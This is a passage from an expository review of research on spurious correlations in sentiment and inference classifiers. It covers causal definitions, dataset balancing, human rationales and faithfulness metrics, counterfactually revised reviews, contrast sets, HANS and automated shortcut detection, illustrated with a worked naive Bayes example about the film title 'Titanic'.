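| "Titanic", positive | 0 | 0 | Naming a different film leaves the opinion as it was |
| "not", negative | high | low | "Not good" needs its "not", but "not only funny but moving" is praise |
| "brilliant", positive | depends on how much other praise there is | high | Adding "the movie is brilliant" usually makes a neutral review positive |

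Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS, which makes "Titanic" completely spurious, "not" largely spurious and "brilliant" only slightly spurious. They admit that the definition is strict, because some context can undo almost any word, and they suggest treating a feature as genuine in practice when its PS is high. In this respect they come close to Gardner and colleagues, but the two groups disagree about words with a high PN. For Joshi and colleagues, even an ideal reader relies on "not", and a model goes wrong when it relies on "not" while ignoring the words around it.

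Joshi and colleagues point out in a footnote that the zeros for "Titanic" have an exception. If a reviewer writes that a film was "on a similar level as Titanic", the title conveys the reviewer's opinion, and replacing it with the name of a notorious flop would reverse the label. The zeros are therefore a judgment about typical reviews. Wang and Culotta tried to estimate something comparable by matching similar existing sentences instead of editing them.

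Joshi and colleagues measured PN on natural language inference data rather than sentiment data. A language model filled in the replacements for a random sample of 20 examples, and the researchers labelled the results. PN was 0.8 for negation words, 0.7 for a large overlap of words between the two sentences, and 0 for punctuation. The figures are rough because there were so few examples, but PN was much lower for punctuation than for the other two features.

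### What balancing the data achieves

If a common cause produced the correlation, an obvious fix is to remove the correlation from the training data, for example by discarding reviews until "Titanic" is equally common under both labels. Joshi and colleagues tested this on natural language inference data. They added two exclamation marks to the end of the second sentence in a quarter of the examples, and 90 per cent of those examples had the label "neutral". For comparison, they also tested a feature that occurs naturally, word overlap between the two sentences.

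They balanced the labels within each group of examples, trained RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, on one group, and tested it on the other. The choice of training group made little difference for exclamation marks but a large difference for overlap. A model trained only on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially where the second sentence followed from the first, even though overlap did not predict the label in the training data. This is probably because the groups require different skills. With high overlap, it may be enough to know that "whole week" and "entire week" mean the same, while with low overlap the model may need to know that northern Canada is cold.

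Deleting the feature from the network's internal representation of the text gave a similar contrast. Removing the overlap sharply reduced accuracy, while removing the exclamation marks hardly changed it.

The experiment supports the distinction, but it probably makes balancing look more effective for film titles than it is. The planted exclamation marks are unrelated to the rest of the text, whereas reviews of *Titanic* also mention ships and drowning. A classifier could still learn the film's reputation from those words even after the title is balanced. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument for balancing assumes that words are independent in a way that is not generally true of language.

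Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue against balancing a dataset fully. They give a training set of four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each of the four words occurs once under each label, so the set fully meets Gardner and colleagues' criterion. A model can still memorise the pairs, and if it has learned that "very good" signals praise, it will misread "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well means adding each phrase again with the opposite label, which leaves nothing to learn. In general, a dataset in which every combination of words is balanced has no signal left, and Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that anyone could find an intermediate level of balancing that removes all the spurious correlations and keeps the meaning.

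Practical attempts to remove these correlations have run into the same problem. Serrano and colleagues reweighted training examples to make thousands of single words less informative, which worked on three of their four datasets. But the models they then trained still showed clear signs of the original correlations, and pairs of adjacent words had become more strongly correlated with the labels. Editing texts by hand doesn't reliably remove the correlations either. Gardner and colleagues examined IMDB reviews that people had minimally edited, always to reverse the label, and found the words about as unbalanced across labels as in the originals. Their analysis suggests that edits should reverse the label only about half the time.

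Schwartz and Stanovsky also think that full balance would be undesirable even if it were possible. Writers leave much unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with what is usually true, for example that people are happy to receive a present. A model trained on data without such regularities would have nothing to fill the gaps with. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, where they see good reason to stop a model from learning the correlation. This exception would cover the first names that Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested.

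### A director's record

A director's name is harder to judge than a pair of planted exclamation marks. If critics have admired most of a director's films, they will probably admire the next one too, because skilled directors tend to make good films, and good films cause favourable opinions.

The causal definitions still treat the name "Spielberg" as irrelevant, because they concern changes to the text of the review. Replacing the name in a finished review doesn't change the writer's opinion. A different director might well have changed that opinion, but only by making a different film.

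A correlation can be useful without a direct causal link. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of bright nights and tides. Neither causes the other, but both depend on the moon, so the brightness of the night predicts the tide quite well and will continue to. From a survey of the research literature, they conclude that machine learning researchers seldom apply a causal definition of spuriousness. Researchers object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, because it fails on new data, because a person would not use it, or because it does harm. A director's name is open to the first objection, since it is irrelevant to what the reviewer wrote, but its correlation with sentiment may hold for years, people constantly use it to choose films, and the harm is slight. Veitch and colleagues likewise leave the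 analyst to decide whether using genre to predict sentiment is reasonable in a given application.

A service that predicts which films a subscriber will like should take the director's record into account. But a classifier meant to identify a reviewer's opinion is wrong to use that record, even where it raises accuracy, because the record, like a film's title, reflects what other people thought. For a studio, the error is worst when reviewers receive a new film differently from the director's earlier ones, which is when the studio most needs to know their opinions.

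Relying on a director's name may still improve a classifier's measured accuracy, depending on how the labels were produced. Lyu and Jin (2023), in *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts*, distinguish a reviewer who chooses a rating and then writes to justify it, a reviewer who writes first and weighs the points to reach a rating, and an annotator who infers the rating from the text. *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?* (2024) notes that established review collections don't show which of the first two processes produced a rating, because nobody surveyed the reviewers as they wrote. In either case, the rating can reflect more of the reviewer's opinion than the text does, so when the text is vague, the director's name helps to predict the rating. An annotator has only the text and some general knowledge, so the name should be less useful for predicting an annotator's label, unless the annotator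 also guesses from the name.

Relying on a word's correlation with the label is most tempting when a review is vague. Schwartz and Stanovsky tried a sentence whose writer is greatly surprised by how a film turned out but doesn't say whether it was better or worse than expected. A RoBERTa classifier called it positive with 99.99 per cent confidence, and three methods for estimating each word's influence all put "great" or "surprise" among the top three. A director's record would be a more sensible basis for a guess, but it would still be a guess about what people in general think of the director. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept such guesses as a fallback but would prefer the model to abstain or ask. Abstaining is better when people will read the classifier's output as the reviewer's own view.

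Names can still be legitimate evidence of a reviewer's opinion. When a reviewer calls a film "as good as early Spielberg" or puts it on the level of *Titanic*, a classifier needs to know what people think of those earlier films to interpret the comparison correctly. Naive Bayes can't confine that knowledge to such sentences, because it gives the title the same weight whether the reviewer is comparing another film with *Titanic* or complaining about *Titanic* itself.

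## What do human rationales reveal about a model's reasons?

A film title can be irrelevant to the opinion in one review and part of it in another, so no list of words that a model shouldn't rely on will separate right reasons from wrong ones in every text. Researchers can instead ask a person to mark the passages in a review that justify its label, which are called rationales. If a model's prediction barely depends on the rationales, it must depend on something else in the review.

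### Teaching a classifier with highlighted reviews

In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) worked with 2,000 film reviews from a later version of Pang and colleagues' collection. One of the three researchers marked rationales in 1,800 of the reviews, knowing each review's label. Annotators were told to mark the most important words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film if the review was positive, or not to see it if the review was negative. They could skim plot summaries and did not have to mark everything. The annotated reviews averaged 8.55 marked passages each.

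The researchers used the passages to train a support vector machine, a classifier that adds up the weights of the words in a review and calls the review positive if the total is above zero. Ordinary training tries to put each review's total on the correct side of zero by a margin of at least 1, and prefers weights whose squares have a small sum. Zaidan and colleagues added a second requirement. For each marked passage, they made a copy of the review without it, called a contrast example, and required the classifier to be less sure of the copy. For a positive review, this means

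score(review) − score(review without the passage) ≥ μ

where μ sets how large the drop must be. For a negative review the signs are reversed. Training may break either requirement at a cost, since few sets of weights could satisfy all of them.

To see what the contrast constraint does, suppose the only training review is "Titanic was wonderful", and ignore "was". Ordinary training requires the weights of "Titanic" and "wonderful" to add up to at least 1. Giving each word 0.5 minimizes the sum of squared weights, because the label alone does not indicate which word made the review positive. Now suppose an annotator marks "wonderful", and μ is 0.8. Deleting "wonderful" lowers the score by its weight, so that weight must be at least 0.8, and "Titanic" needs only 0.2. If μ is 1, "Titanic" needs no weight. The constraint does not directly limit the weight of "Titanic", which falls only because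 "wonderful" now supplies more of the required total.

With 1,600 training reviews, the rationales raised accuracy on 200 test reviews from 88.5 to 92.2 per cent, removing about a third of the errors. With rationales for only half of the training reviews, accuracy was 91.7 per cent. The test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so the gain does not show that the classifier had stopped using any shortcuts.

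Another experiment by Zaidan and colleagues reveals more about shortcuts. They trained one ordinary classifier on reviews with the rationales deleted and another on the rationales alone. Both did worse than a classifier trained on complete reviews, but the one trained only on rationales did worst. The text the annotator left unmarked was therefore more useful for learning to label reviews than the text marked as evidence.

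An ordinary classifier also trains on the text the annotator left unmarked, and can use anything in it that predicts the label, including names and titles. Some of that text was probably legitimate evidence, because the annotator was allowed to skip things. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) included these reviews in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, and paid people to mark part of the collection again, exhaustively. They report that the new rationales covered 19.1 per cent of the text in 50 reviews, while the original rationales covered 9.4 per cent of the training reviews. The classifier trained on rationales alone also had about a tenth as much text to learn from, and was not trained on the plot summaries that fill the test reviews. The experiment therefore shows that unmarked text predicts the label, but not how much of that text is spurious or how heavily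 a classifier trained on complete reviews relies on it.

### Removing the evidence from a finished model

A contrast example can also serve to examine a model after training. DeYoung and colleagues define two measures, both of which start from the probability p that the model gives to its own prediction:

comprehensiveness = p(review) − p(review without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(review) − p(rationale alone)

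If the model relied on the rationale, removing it should lower the probability sharply, so comprehensiveness should be high. Keeping only the rationale should change the probability little, so sufficiency should be close to zero. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, because a high value means the rationale is insufficient. DeYoung and colleagues devised the measures for passages selected by a model or an explanation method. When applied to a passage that a person marked, the measures indicate how much the model depends on what that person considers evidence.

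The naive Bayes classifier from the made-up counts gives "Titanic was wonderful" a probability of 0.978 of being positive. An annotator would mark "wonderful" as the rationale. Without it, the title is the only evidence left, and the probability falls to 0.900, so comprehensiveness is 0.078. With only "wonderful" left, the probability is 0.833, so sufficiency is 0.145. Because "was" has no effect, removing "Titanic" also lowers the probability by 0.145, almost twice as much as removing "wonderful" does.

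A second classifier has the same weight for "wonderful" but none for the title, and a third has the same weight for the title but none for "wonderful". All three label the review correctly.

| Classifier | Comprehensiveness of "wonderful" | Sufficiency of "wonderful" |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the title and the opinion | 0.078 | 0.145 |
| Uses only the opinion | 0.333 | 0 |
| Uses only the title | 0 | 0.400 |

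A poor result is a reason to look at the unmarked words, but those words may be good evidence. Suppose a review calls a film "superb" and "wonderful", each word has odds of 5 to 1, and the annotator marks only "wonderful". A classifier that uses only these two words scores 0.128 on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, close to the values in the first row of the table. Exhaustive marking reduces this problem, which is why DeYoung and colleagues paid for it.

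The raw scores also depend on the model's initial confidence. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, found that human rationales don't necessarily score well, and that the scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. In data on personal attacks, even very short or empty rationales seemed sufficient for the label "no attack", presumably because the model gave that label to an empty text anyway. They therefore relate both measures to the change in probability when the model receives no text. For "Titanic was wonderful", the probability falls from 0.978 to 0.5, a drop of 0.478, and deleting "wonderful" produces only 16 per cent of that drop.

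Carton and colleagues also tracked the two measures during training. Both could keep changing considerably after accuracy had leveled off, so two versions of a model with the same accuracy may depend on human rationales to different degrees.

### A good score with little overlap

One way to know which words a model used is to withhold the others. In 2016, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola proposed a model in which one network reads the whole review and selects some of its tokens, and a second network predicts the label from those tokens alone. The selected tokens are the model rationale. During training, the model samples selections at random and makes those that lead to correct labels more probable, while a penalty favours short, connected passages. This training requires labels but no human rationales.

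DeYoung and colleagues rebuilt this model with BERT and trained it on the film reviews, once with labels only and once with human rationales as well.

| Measure | Labels only | Labels and human rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, macro F1 | 92.0 | 91.4 |
| Overlap with human rationales, token F1 | 32.2 | 28.5 |
| Overlap with human rationales, passage F1 | 1.2 | 12.4 |

All three measures combine precision and recall. For tokens, precision is the share of the model's selected tokens that people also marked, and recall is the share of the marked tokens that the model selected. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are. The passage score counts a selected passage as correct if the tokens it shares with a marked passage make up more than half of the tokens that either covers. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for positive and negative reviews,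 and it is usually close to accuracy when there are equal numbers of both.

The model labels reviews almost as well as people do, but its selections match theirs badly. Its token F1 of 32.2 is weaker evidence than it seems that the model is right for the wrong reasons. If people mark 19.1 per cent of a review, a model that selects every word has a precision of 19.1 per cent, a recall of 100 per cent and a token F1 of 32.1. A model scoring 32.2 could therefore have selected far too much, including all the right evidence, or a modest number of words, mostly the wrong ones. The passage score of 1.2 rules out a close match with the human passages, but it would be low in either case.

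The selected words may not be the model's whole reason, either. DeYoung and colleagues call such models faithful by construction because the second network receives only the selected words, but they add in a footnote that this assumes the two networks are independent. In Lei's design, the networks are trained together. The first could in principle detect the sentiment from the whole review, including the title, and signal it to the second by selecting a comma for a positive review and a full stop for a negative one.

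Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, scored the label and the evidence together. They tested a pipeline from ERASER in which one BERT model picks a sentence and another labels the review from it. The pipeline labelled 86.0 per cent of film reviews correctly. In 82.4 per cent of all reviews, the label was correct and the chosen sentence overlapped a human rationale, but in only 40.7 per cent was the label correct and a whole rationale covered. The 40.7 per cent figure is the closest they have to a measure of being right for the right reasons, though it may be too low because a single sentence cannot cover a rationale that runs over several. Since the model may have used words outside the rationale in the chosen sentence, the 82.4 per cent figure may be too high.

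Glockner and colleagues also had a model find its own best sentence without human rationales. This worked on two other tasks but reached only 60.6 per cent on film reviews, which often mix praise and criticism. In their example, four sentences praise the actors and a subplot before the fifth concludes that the film "ultimately fails". Each of the first four does express a favourable opinion, but a reader needs the whole review to know that the fifth decides the label.

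### Plausible and faithful explanations

Overlap with human rationales measures whether an explanation is plausible (people would find it convincing), not whether it is faithful (it reflects what the model actually used). DeYoung and colleagues show how much plausibility and faithfulness can differ by explaining the same film-review classifier, which had a macro F1 of 97.0, in different ways.

One explanation used attention weights, which set how much each token contributes to the network's summary of the text. Another used LIME, a method that repeatedly deletes random words and fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs. The plausibility score below is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the explanation ranks human-marked tokens first. The other two columns are averages over deleting or keeping the top 1 to 50 per cent of tokens.

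| Explanation | Plausibility | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed better with people, while the words LIME picked had a larger effect on the prediction. LIME has some advantage on this test, since it learns from deletions and the test consists of deletions. LIME agreed with people barely more than random scores did, even though it was clearly much better than random at identifying words that mattered to the model.

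A plausible explanation can mislead someone looking for shortcuts more than an implausible one would. If an explanation of the naive Bayes classifier highlighted only "wonderful", it would satisfy most readers but hide the larger contribution of the title, "Titanic". A faithful explanation would highlight "Titanic" and agree less well with the human rationale. Low agreement can therefore mean that the explanation is bad, or that it accurately describes a bad model. Only a test on the model itself, such as deleting the highlighted words, can distinguish the two.

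### How far people agree on the evidence

All these comparisons treat the human rationale as correct, but people who agree on the label often disagree about the evidence. Zaidan and colleagues paid two students to mark the evidence in the same reviews. One marked about 5 passages per review and the other about 10. Even with any overlap counted as a match, the second student marked 69.6 per cent of the first one's passages, and the first marked only 42.3 per cent of the second one's. A model that agreed perfectly with the first student would appear to miss much of the evidence if judged against the second.

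In *Explaining Why*, Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues had 332 people label the same ten film reviews and mark the words that supported their labels. The labels were nearly unanimous, but agreement on the rationales was only about 0.3 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Nearly everyone marked a few of the same words, and people differed most over indirect remarks, negation and complicated sentences. Among those who received Zaidan and colleagues' instructions, a quarter marked less than 8.8 per cent of the words and another quarter marked more than 18.2 per cent.

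DeYoung and colleagues report much better agreement for ERASER's film reviews, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 on a similar scale. But they compared each of two annotators with a majority vote that included the annotator's own choices, which makes agreement look higher.

The software also affected the results. Sullivan and colleagues' participants typically marked about 12 per cent of the words if they could drag the mouse across a phrase, and about 5 per cent if they had to click each word. The first group tended to mark "worst movie I have seen" and the second only "worst movie". Neither is wrong, but a model that selects "worst" gets a different overlap score against each.

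Rewording the instructions had little effect in that experiment, but Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, found larger differences. They tested seven sets of instructions, some with worked examples, on 100 short texts from film reviews. Annotators marked 21 per cent of the words on average when asked which ones would lower their confidence in the sentiment if removed, and 45 per cent when shown examples of long highlighted passages. Annotations made under different instructions mostly agreed poorly. The instructions also affected how plausible explanations of the same BERT classifier appeared. For Integrated Gradients, a common attribution method, agreement with the annotators ranged from a kappa of 0.34 to 0.47. Chiang and Lee could not find the exact instructions used to collect ERASER's exhaustive film-review rationales, so nobody can tell how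 much those instructions influenced the overlap scores.

A rationale can even contain the shortcut. One of the model passages in Zaidan and colleagues' guidelines is "you will enjoy the hell out of American Pie". If a classifier relied on "American Pie", its evidence would lie inside the rationale and count as correct. Training on the passage could make matters worse. The contrast constraint requires only that deleting the passage lower the score by μ, and the weights of "American" and "Pie" can help to meet that requirement as well as the weight of "enjoy" can. (The title escapes if it occurs elsewhere in the review, because the classifier records only whether a word is present, and deleting one of two mentions changes nothing.)

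People sometimes mark a name on purpose. Sullivan and colleagues asked some participants to mark words that pointed towards the label they had not chosen. In a hostile review, 7 out of 18 people marked "Madsen fans", a reference to an actor, under each of two sets of instructions, but only 2 out of 18 did so under instructions that emphasised what would generalise. A mention of an actor's fans may well hint that somebody will like the film.

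In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) tried to account for such habits. They call the irrelevant words in a rationale "innocent bystanders" and train the classifier together with a second model that predicts which words the annotator will highlight. In the second model, a word is more likely to be highlighted if it is strong evidence for the label or if the word next to it is highlighted. The model can therefore attribute the highlighting of "Pie" to the annotator's reluctance to stop in the middle of a phrase, which makes the classifier less likely to treat the word as praise. The second model has separate settings for each annotator, since some highlight whole sentences and others mark single words. This method used the rationales more effectively than the contrast constraint had.

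The same passage can support opposite conclusions. In Zaidan and colleagues' study, one annotator marked the comparison of "Beloved" to "an incredibly difficult chamber drama paired with a ghost story" as a reason to see the film. Another, who had misjudged the review as negative, marked part of the same sentence as a reason to stay away. Whether "difficult" is praise depends on the reader's taste, so more careful marking would not resolve the disagreement.

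### Rationales from language models

Language models can now mark rationales themselves, so their choices can be compared directly with people's. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, asked four openly available models to label film-review sentences and, if the label was correct, to pick out the words that supported it. In a later version of the study, which includes Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, the models' macro F1 on the main English set was 0.98 or 0.99. Their agreement with human rationales was mostly moderate, with a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6. As in the older experiments, the models matched people much less closely on the evidence than on the labels. But given how much people disagree among themselves about the evidence, moderate agreement is no sign that the models were using shortcuts.

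Some researchers use language models in place of human annotators. *Learning to Explain* (2026) describes refining a prompt with the help of 30 hand-marked film-review sentences before applying it to a large training set. With the chosen prompt, the model found 77 per cent of the words people had marked, and 58 per cent of the words it highlighted were among them. These scores may be too high if they were measured on the same sentences that guided the prompt.

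Producing human-like rationales shows that a model can find evidence for a label, but not that it can report what determined its own prediction. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes this argument and notes that people have the same weakness, since they can give convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes an experimenter has secretly manipulated. Zaidan and colleagues' main annotator knew each label before looking for reasons, so those rationales are also justifications rather than records of how someone reached a verdict. That is a reason not to treat a model's own rationale as an account of its workings, but the human rationales can still serve as a standard for judging whether a model's evidence justifies its output.

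In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) measured faithfulness and plausibility on ERASER's film reviews and on an inference task. They had ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families label a text, edit it as little as possible to change their own label, and then label the edited version. An edit counted as faithful if the label changed. Plausibility was the share of the changes to the text that fell inside human rationales.

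Larger models made edits that matched human rationales better and changed the label more often. With each doubling in model size, the share of edits that changed the label rose by about 12 percentage points. But when Kalyvas and colleagues told the models to identify the key evidence first and then edit it, the edits matched human rationales better and changed the label less often, so the prompt made the explanations more plausible but less faithful.

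For example, most people asked to reverse the sentiment of "Titanic was wonderful" would replace "wonderful" with "dull". This edit changes only a word in the human rationale, but the naive Bayes classifier labels "Titanic was dull" as positive.

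## How can one test whether a model relies on a suspected word?

The naive Bayes classifier's mistake on "Titanic was dull" suggests that it relies on the film's title, but a classifier that had never learned the word "dull" could make the same mistake. To show that the title caused the mistake, one has to compare texts that differ only in the title. The table gives the classifier's probability of a positive label for four short reviews.

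| Film | "… was wonderful" | "… was dull" |
|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 0.978 | 0.643 |
| A film whose title carries no weight | 0.833 | 0.167 |

Within each column, the title changes but the opinion doesn't, so a good classifier's output should stay the same. Here the probability falls in both columns, but the label changes only for the hostile review. Someone who tested only favourable reviews and looked only at the labels would conclude that the title had no effect. Recording probabilities is safer, as is choosing texts in which the suspected word and the opinion point to different labels.

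Within each row, the title stays the same and the opinion reverses, so the correct label reverses too. The classifier gets this reversal right in the bottom row and wrong in the top row. It therefore responds correctly to the word "dull", and the title causes the error in the top row.

A good model needs words like "not", so changing only the suspected word does not work for them. Joshi and colleagues recommend keeping such a word fixed and changing the text around it to see whether the model bases its prediction on that word alone. They warn that this always introduces other words, and the model may fail because of those instead.

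### Reviews rewritten to mean the opposite

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had people reverse the opinion in whole film reviews. They excluded the longest fifth of the IMDB training reviews and drew 2,500 from the rest, half positive and half negative. Each review went to two paid workers on Mechanical Turk, who were told to rewrite it so that the opposite label applied, keep it coherent and change nothing unnecessarily. The researchers read all the revisions, rejected about 2 per cent, and picked one at random for each original. They had no acceptable revision for 60 reviews, which left 2,440 pairs, 488 of them for testing.

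Many workers just replaced adjectives, but others were more inventive. One turned praise for a "deep and realistic view" into sarcasm by putting "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks and asking "who are they kidding?" Another changed one of the "worst ever scenes" to one of the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. When two workers edited the same review, only about a quarter of the positions changed by either were changed by both, and in the longest reviews about a sixth. A word that one worker left alone may therefore have seemed important to another.

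The revised reviews can test for shortcuts because the workers may not make unnecessary changes. Suppose 100 of the original reviews contain the word "horror" and 70 of them are negative. If the workers reverse each review's sentiment but leave the word in place, 70 of the 100 revised reviews are positive. Treating "horror" as a sign of a negative review therefore helps a classifier on the originals and hurts it on the revisions. In the two sets together, 100 reviews with "horror" are positive and 100 are negative, so the word alone does not help a classifier trained on both to predict sentiment.

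Kaushik and colleagues tried several kinds of classifier, including a Bi-LSTM, a neural network that processes text word by word in both directions. Unlike BERT, it was not trained on other text beforehand. The table gives the percentage of test reviews that each network labelled correctly.

| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, originals | Bi-LSTM, revised | BERT, originals | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
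| 1,700 originals | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400 originals | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 originals and 1,700 revised | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

The Bi-LSTM trained on originals did little better than guessing on the revised reviews, and a naive Bayes classifier did slightly worse than guessing, at 47.3 per cent. Training on both sets brought the Bi-LSTM to 92.0 per cent on the revised reviews and 81.5 on the originals (81.7 in the paper's text). Having twice as many reviews does not explain the improvement, since training on 3,400 originals raised accuracy on the revised reviews only to 59.6 per cent. BERT's accuracy fell much less on the revised reviews, by 5.2 percentage points, or about 25 of the 488 test reviews. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that earlier training on a larger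 body of text, where the spurious patterns may not have held, protected BERT.

The weights of a linear support vector machine changed as expected from the "horror" arithmetic. When the researchers trained it on the originals alone, "romantic" was among its strongest positive words and "horror" among its strongest negative ones. Its strongest words also included unlikely ones such as "has", "minutes" and "script". After training on both sets, these words no longer predicted sentiment. Kaushik and colleagues say this is because people never edit such words, which is not quite accurate. "Even" is on their list of seemingly irrelevant words, but it is also among the words that workers most often removed from negative reviews and most often inserted.

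### Other explanations for the fall

A classifier that relies only on opinion words, and not on shortcuts, could still lose accuracy on the revised reviews. Some of the workers' edits use sarcasm or faint praise, such as "only slightly more intriguing", which are harder to recognise than a plain complaint.

However, the revised reviews are not inherently difficult to classify. Networks trained on them scored higher on new revised reviews than networks trained on originals scored on new originals (89.1 against 79.3 per cent for the Bi-LSTM). Classifiers trained on originals make errors on revised reviews possibly because the workers' writing style differs from that of the originals.

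The workers wrote differently from ordinary reviewers. BERT correctly classified reviews as original or revised 77.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Workers often inserted "great", "best" and "amazing" when making a review positive, so a classifier trained on revised reviews could score well by learning a few words the workers favoured. *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (Schmaltz, 2019) also reports previously undescribed artifacts in these reviews, which are patterns created by how people produced the data.

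Another experiment by Kaushik and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the unedited text contributes. They cut the edited passages out of the training reviews, trained classifiers on the rest, and tested them on complete originals. The remaining text would fit either label, since the workers had kept it when they reversed the opinion. The support vector machine, naive Bayes and the Bi-LSTM still scored between 57.8 and 60.2 per cent, while BERT, at 49.2, learned nothing useful. The unedited text therefore predicts the label only weakly. It probably explains only part of the Bi-LSTM's drop of nearly 24 points, and unfamiliar wording probably explains much of the rest.

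The 77.3 per cent also matters for training on both sets. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that a model that can recognise revised reviews could learn separate rules for originals and revisions, and so score well on both while still using a shortcut. The best evidence against this is that training on both sets also helped on texts that nobody had revised. Compared with training on 3,400 originals, it raised the Bi-LSTM's accuracy from 65.9 to 82.7 per cent on Amazon product reviews and from 55.3 to 68.7 per cent on tweets. BERT gained 5.1 points on the Amazon reviews and 3.6 on the tweets. Of the five kinds of classifier tested on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews, only one did worse, by less than a point on Amazon reviews. Later researchers have disputed how generally such training helps.

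Even if shortcuts did cause most of the fall, one could not identify them from the revised reviews, because anything the workers left unchanged, from the director's name to the punctuation, could have contributed. To find out whether a particular title misleads the model, one still has to swap that title.

### Contrast sets and HANS

The workers who revised the reviews were not experts on what the data should test. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends that the people who built a dataset edit some of its test examples themselves, usually so that the correct label changes. The paper calls each group of similar texts a contrast set. The editors should not look at any model's output while they work, because they might then test the quirks of that one model.

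The researchers did this for ten datasets, including IMDB, and models scored up to 25 per cent lower on the edited examples than on the original tests. They proposed a stricter score, consistency, which counts a contrast set as correct only if the model labels every text in it correctly. The naive Bayes classifier gets one of "Titanic was wonderful" and "Titanic was dull" right, so its accuracy on the pair is 50 per cent but its consistency is zero. Failing on a contrast set shows that a model has not learned the task properly. A model may still pass without having learned it, because nobody can write out every text that resembles the original.

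McCoy and colleagues generated new examples, rather than editing existing ones, to test their suspicion that natural language inference models assume a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. Their test set, HANS, includes pairs such as "The actor was paid by the judge" and "The actor paid the judge", where that rule gives the wrong answer. BERT was right on at most 16 per cent of such pairs, depending on the type, while guessing would be right on 50 per cent.

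McCoy and colleagues also checked whether the sentences were too hard by giving some of them to people. Paid workers answered 76 per cent correctly, and did about equally well whether or not the second sentence followed from the first. BERT was nearly always right when the second sentence followed. Difficult sentences might lower BERT's score, but they would not explain why its errors all go in one direction.

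A low score on HANS can exaggerate how much a model depends on overlapping words. Joshi and colleagues compared its counterexamples with counterexamples from ordinary test data whose sentence pairs also shared most of their words. RoBERTa-large got 56.2 per cent of the HANS examples right and 93.6 per cent of the ordinary ones. HANS requires knowledge of constructions that were rare in the training data, such as the passive, so some of the errors may come from unfamiliarity with those constructions rather than from a shortcut.

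### Suspicions written as code

All these tests start from a person's suspicion or edits. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the whole sequence, from proposing a pattern to testing whether a model uses it.

A language model, GPT-4o, first reads training examples without their labels, 40 at a time, and proposes patterns that seem irrelevant to the task. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as "contains 'superb', 'excellent' or 'wonderful'". A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description. For natural language inference, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns from 5,000 examples, and 172 remained after the program discarded faulty patterns and merged similar ones.

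Next, a statistical filter keeps a pattern only if it goes with one label more often than chance would explain in two separate parts of the data. The association must also be reasonably strong, so the odds of the label when the pattern is present must be at least 1.5 times the odds when it is absent. This is an odds ratio of 1.5. In the made-up naive Bayes counts, 90 of the 100 reviews that name *Titanic* are positive and so are 410 of the other 900, so the odds ratio is (90/10) / (410/490), or 10.8. For "wonderful" it is 6.0. Both words would pass, since this filter, like the z-test, only measures correlation. The program then ranks the patterns that pass and keeps the top ten.

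The program then uses the trained model for the first time, on training examples that contain the pattern but whose correct label differs from the one associated with it, such as hostile reviews of *Titanic*. If the model wrongly predicts the associated label on these examples more often than it does without the pattern, the pattern goes on to the last test.

For that test, GPT-4o edits examples so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same. The pattern's own code confirms that it is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited text without knowing the intended answer. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. Over the N accepted edits, the program then computes

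mean change = (1/N) × sum of (p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text))

where p is the model's probability for the label that goes with the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava count the pattern as in use if the probability falls by more than 0.03 on average and a statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation. For the two short reviews of *Titanic*, replacing the title with one that has no weight changes the naive Bayes classifier's probability of a positive label by −0.145 and −0.476. The mean is −0.31, ten times the threshold.

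### Correlated with the label but unused

BERT used nine of the ten patterns on natural language inference in each of three training runs. When the two sentences shared more than half their words, removing the overlap lowered the probability BERT assigned to the second following from the first by an average of 13.2 percentage points. Removing negation words from the second sentence lowered the probability it assigned to a contradiction by 7.9 points.

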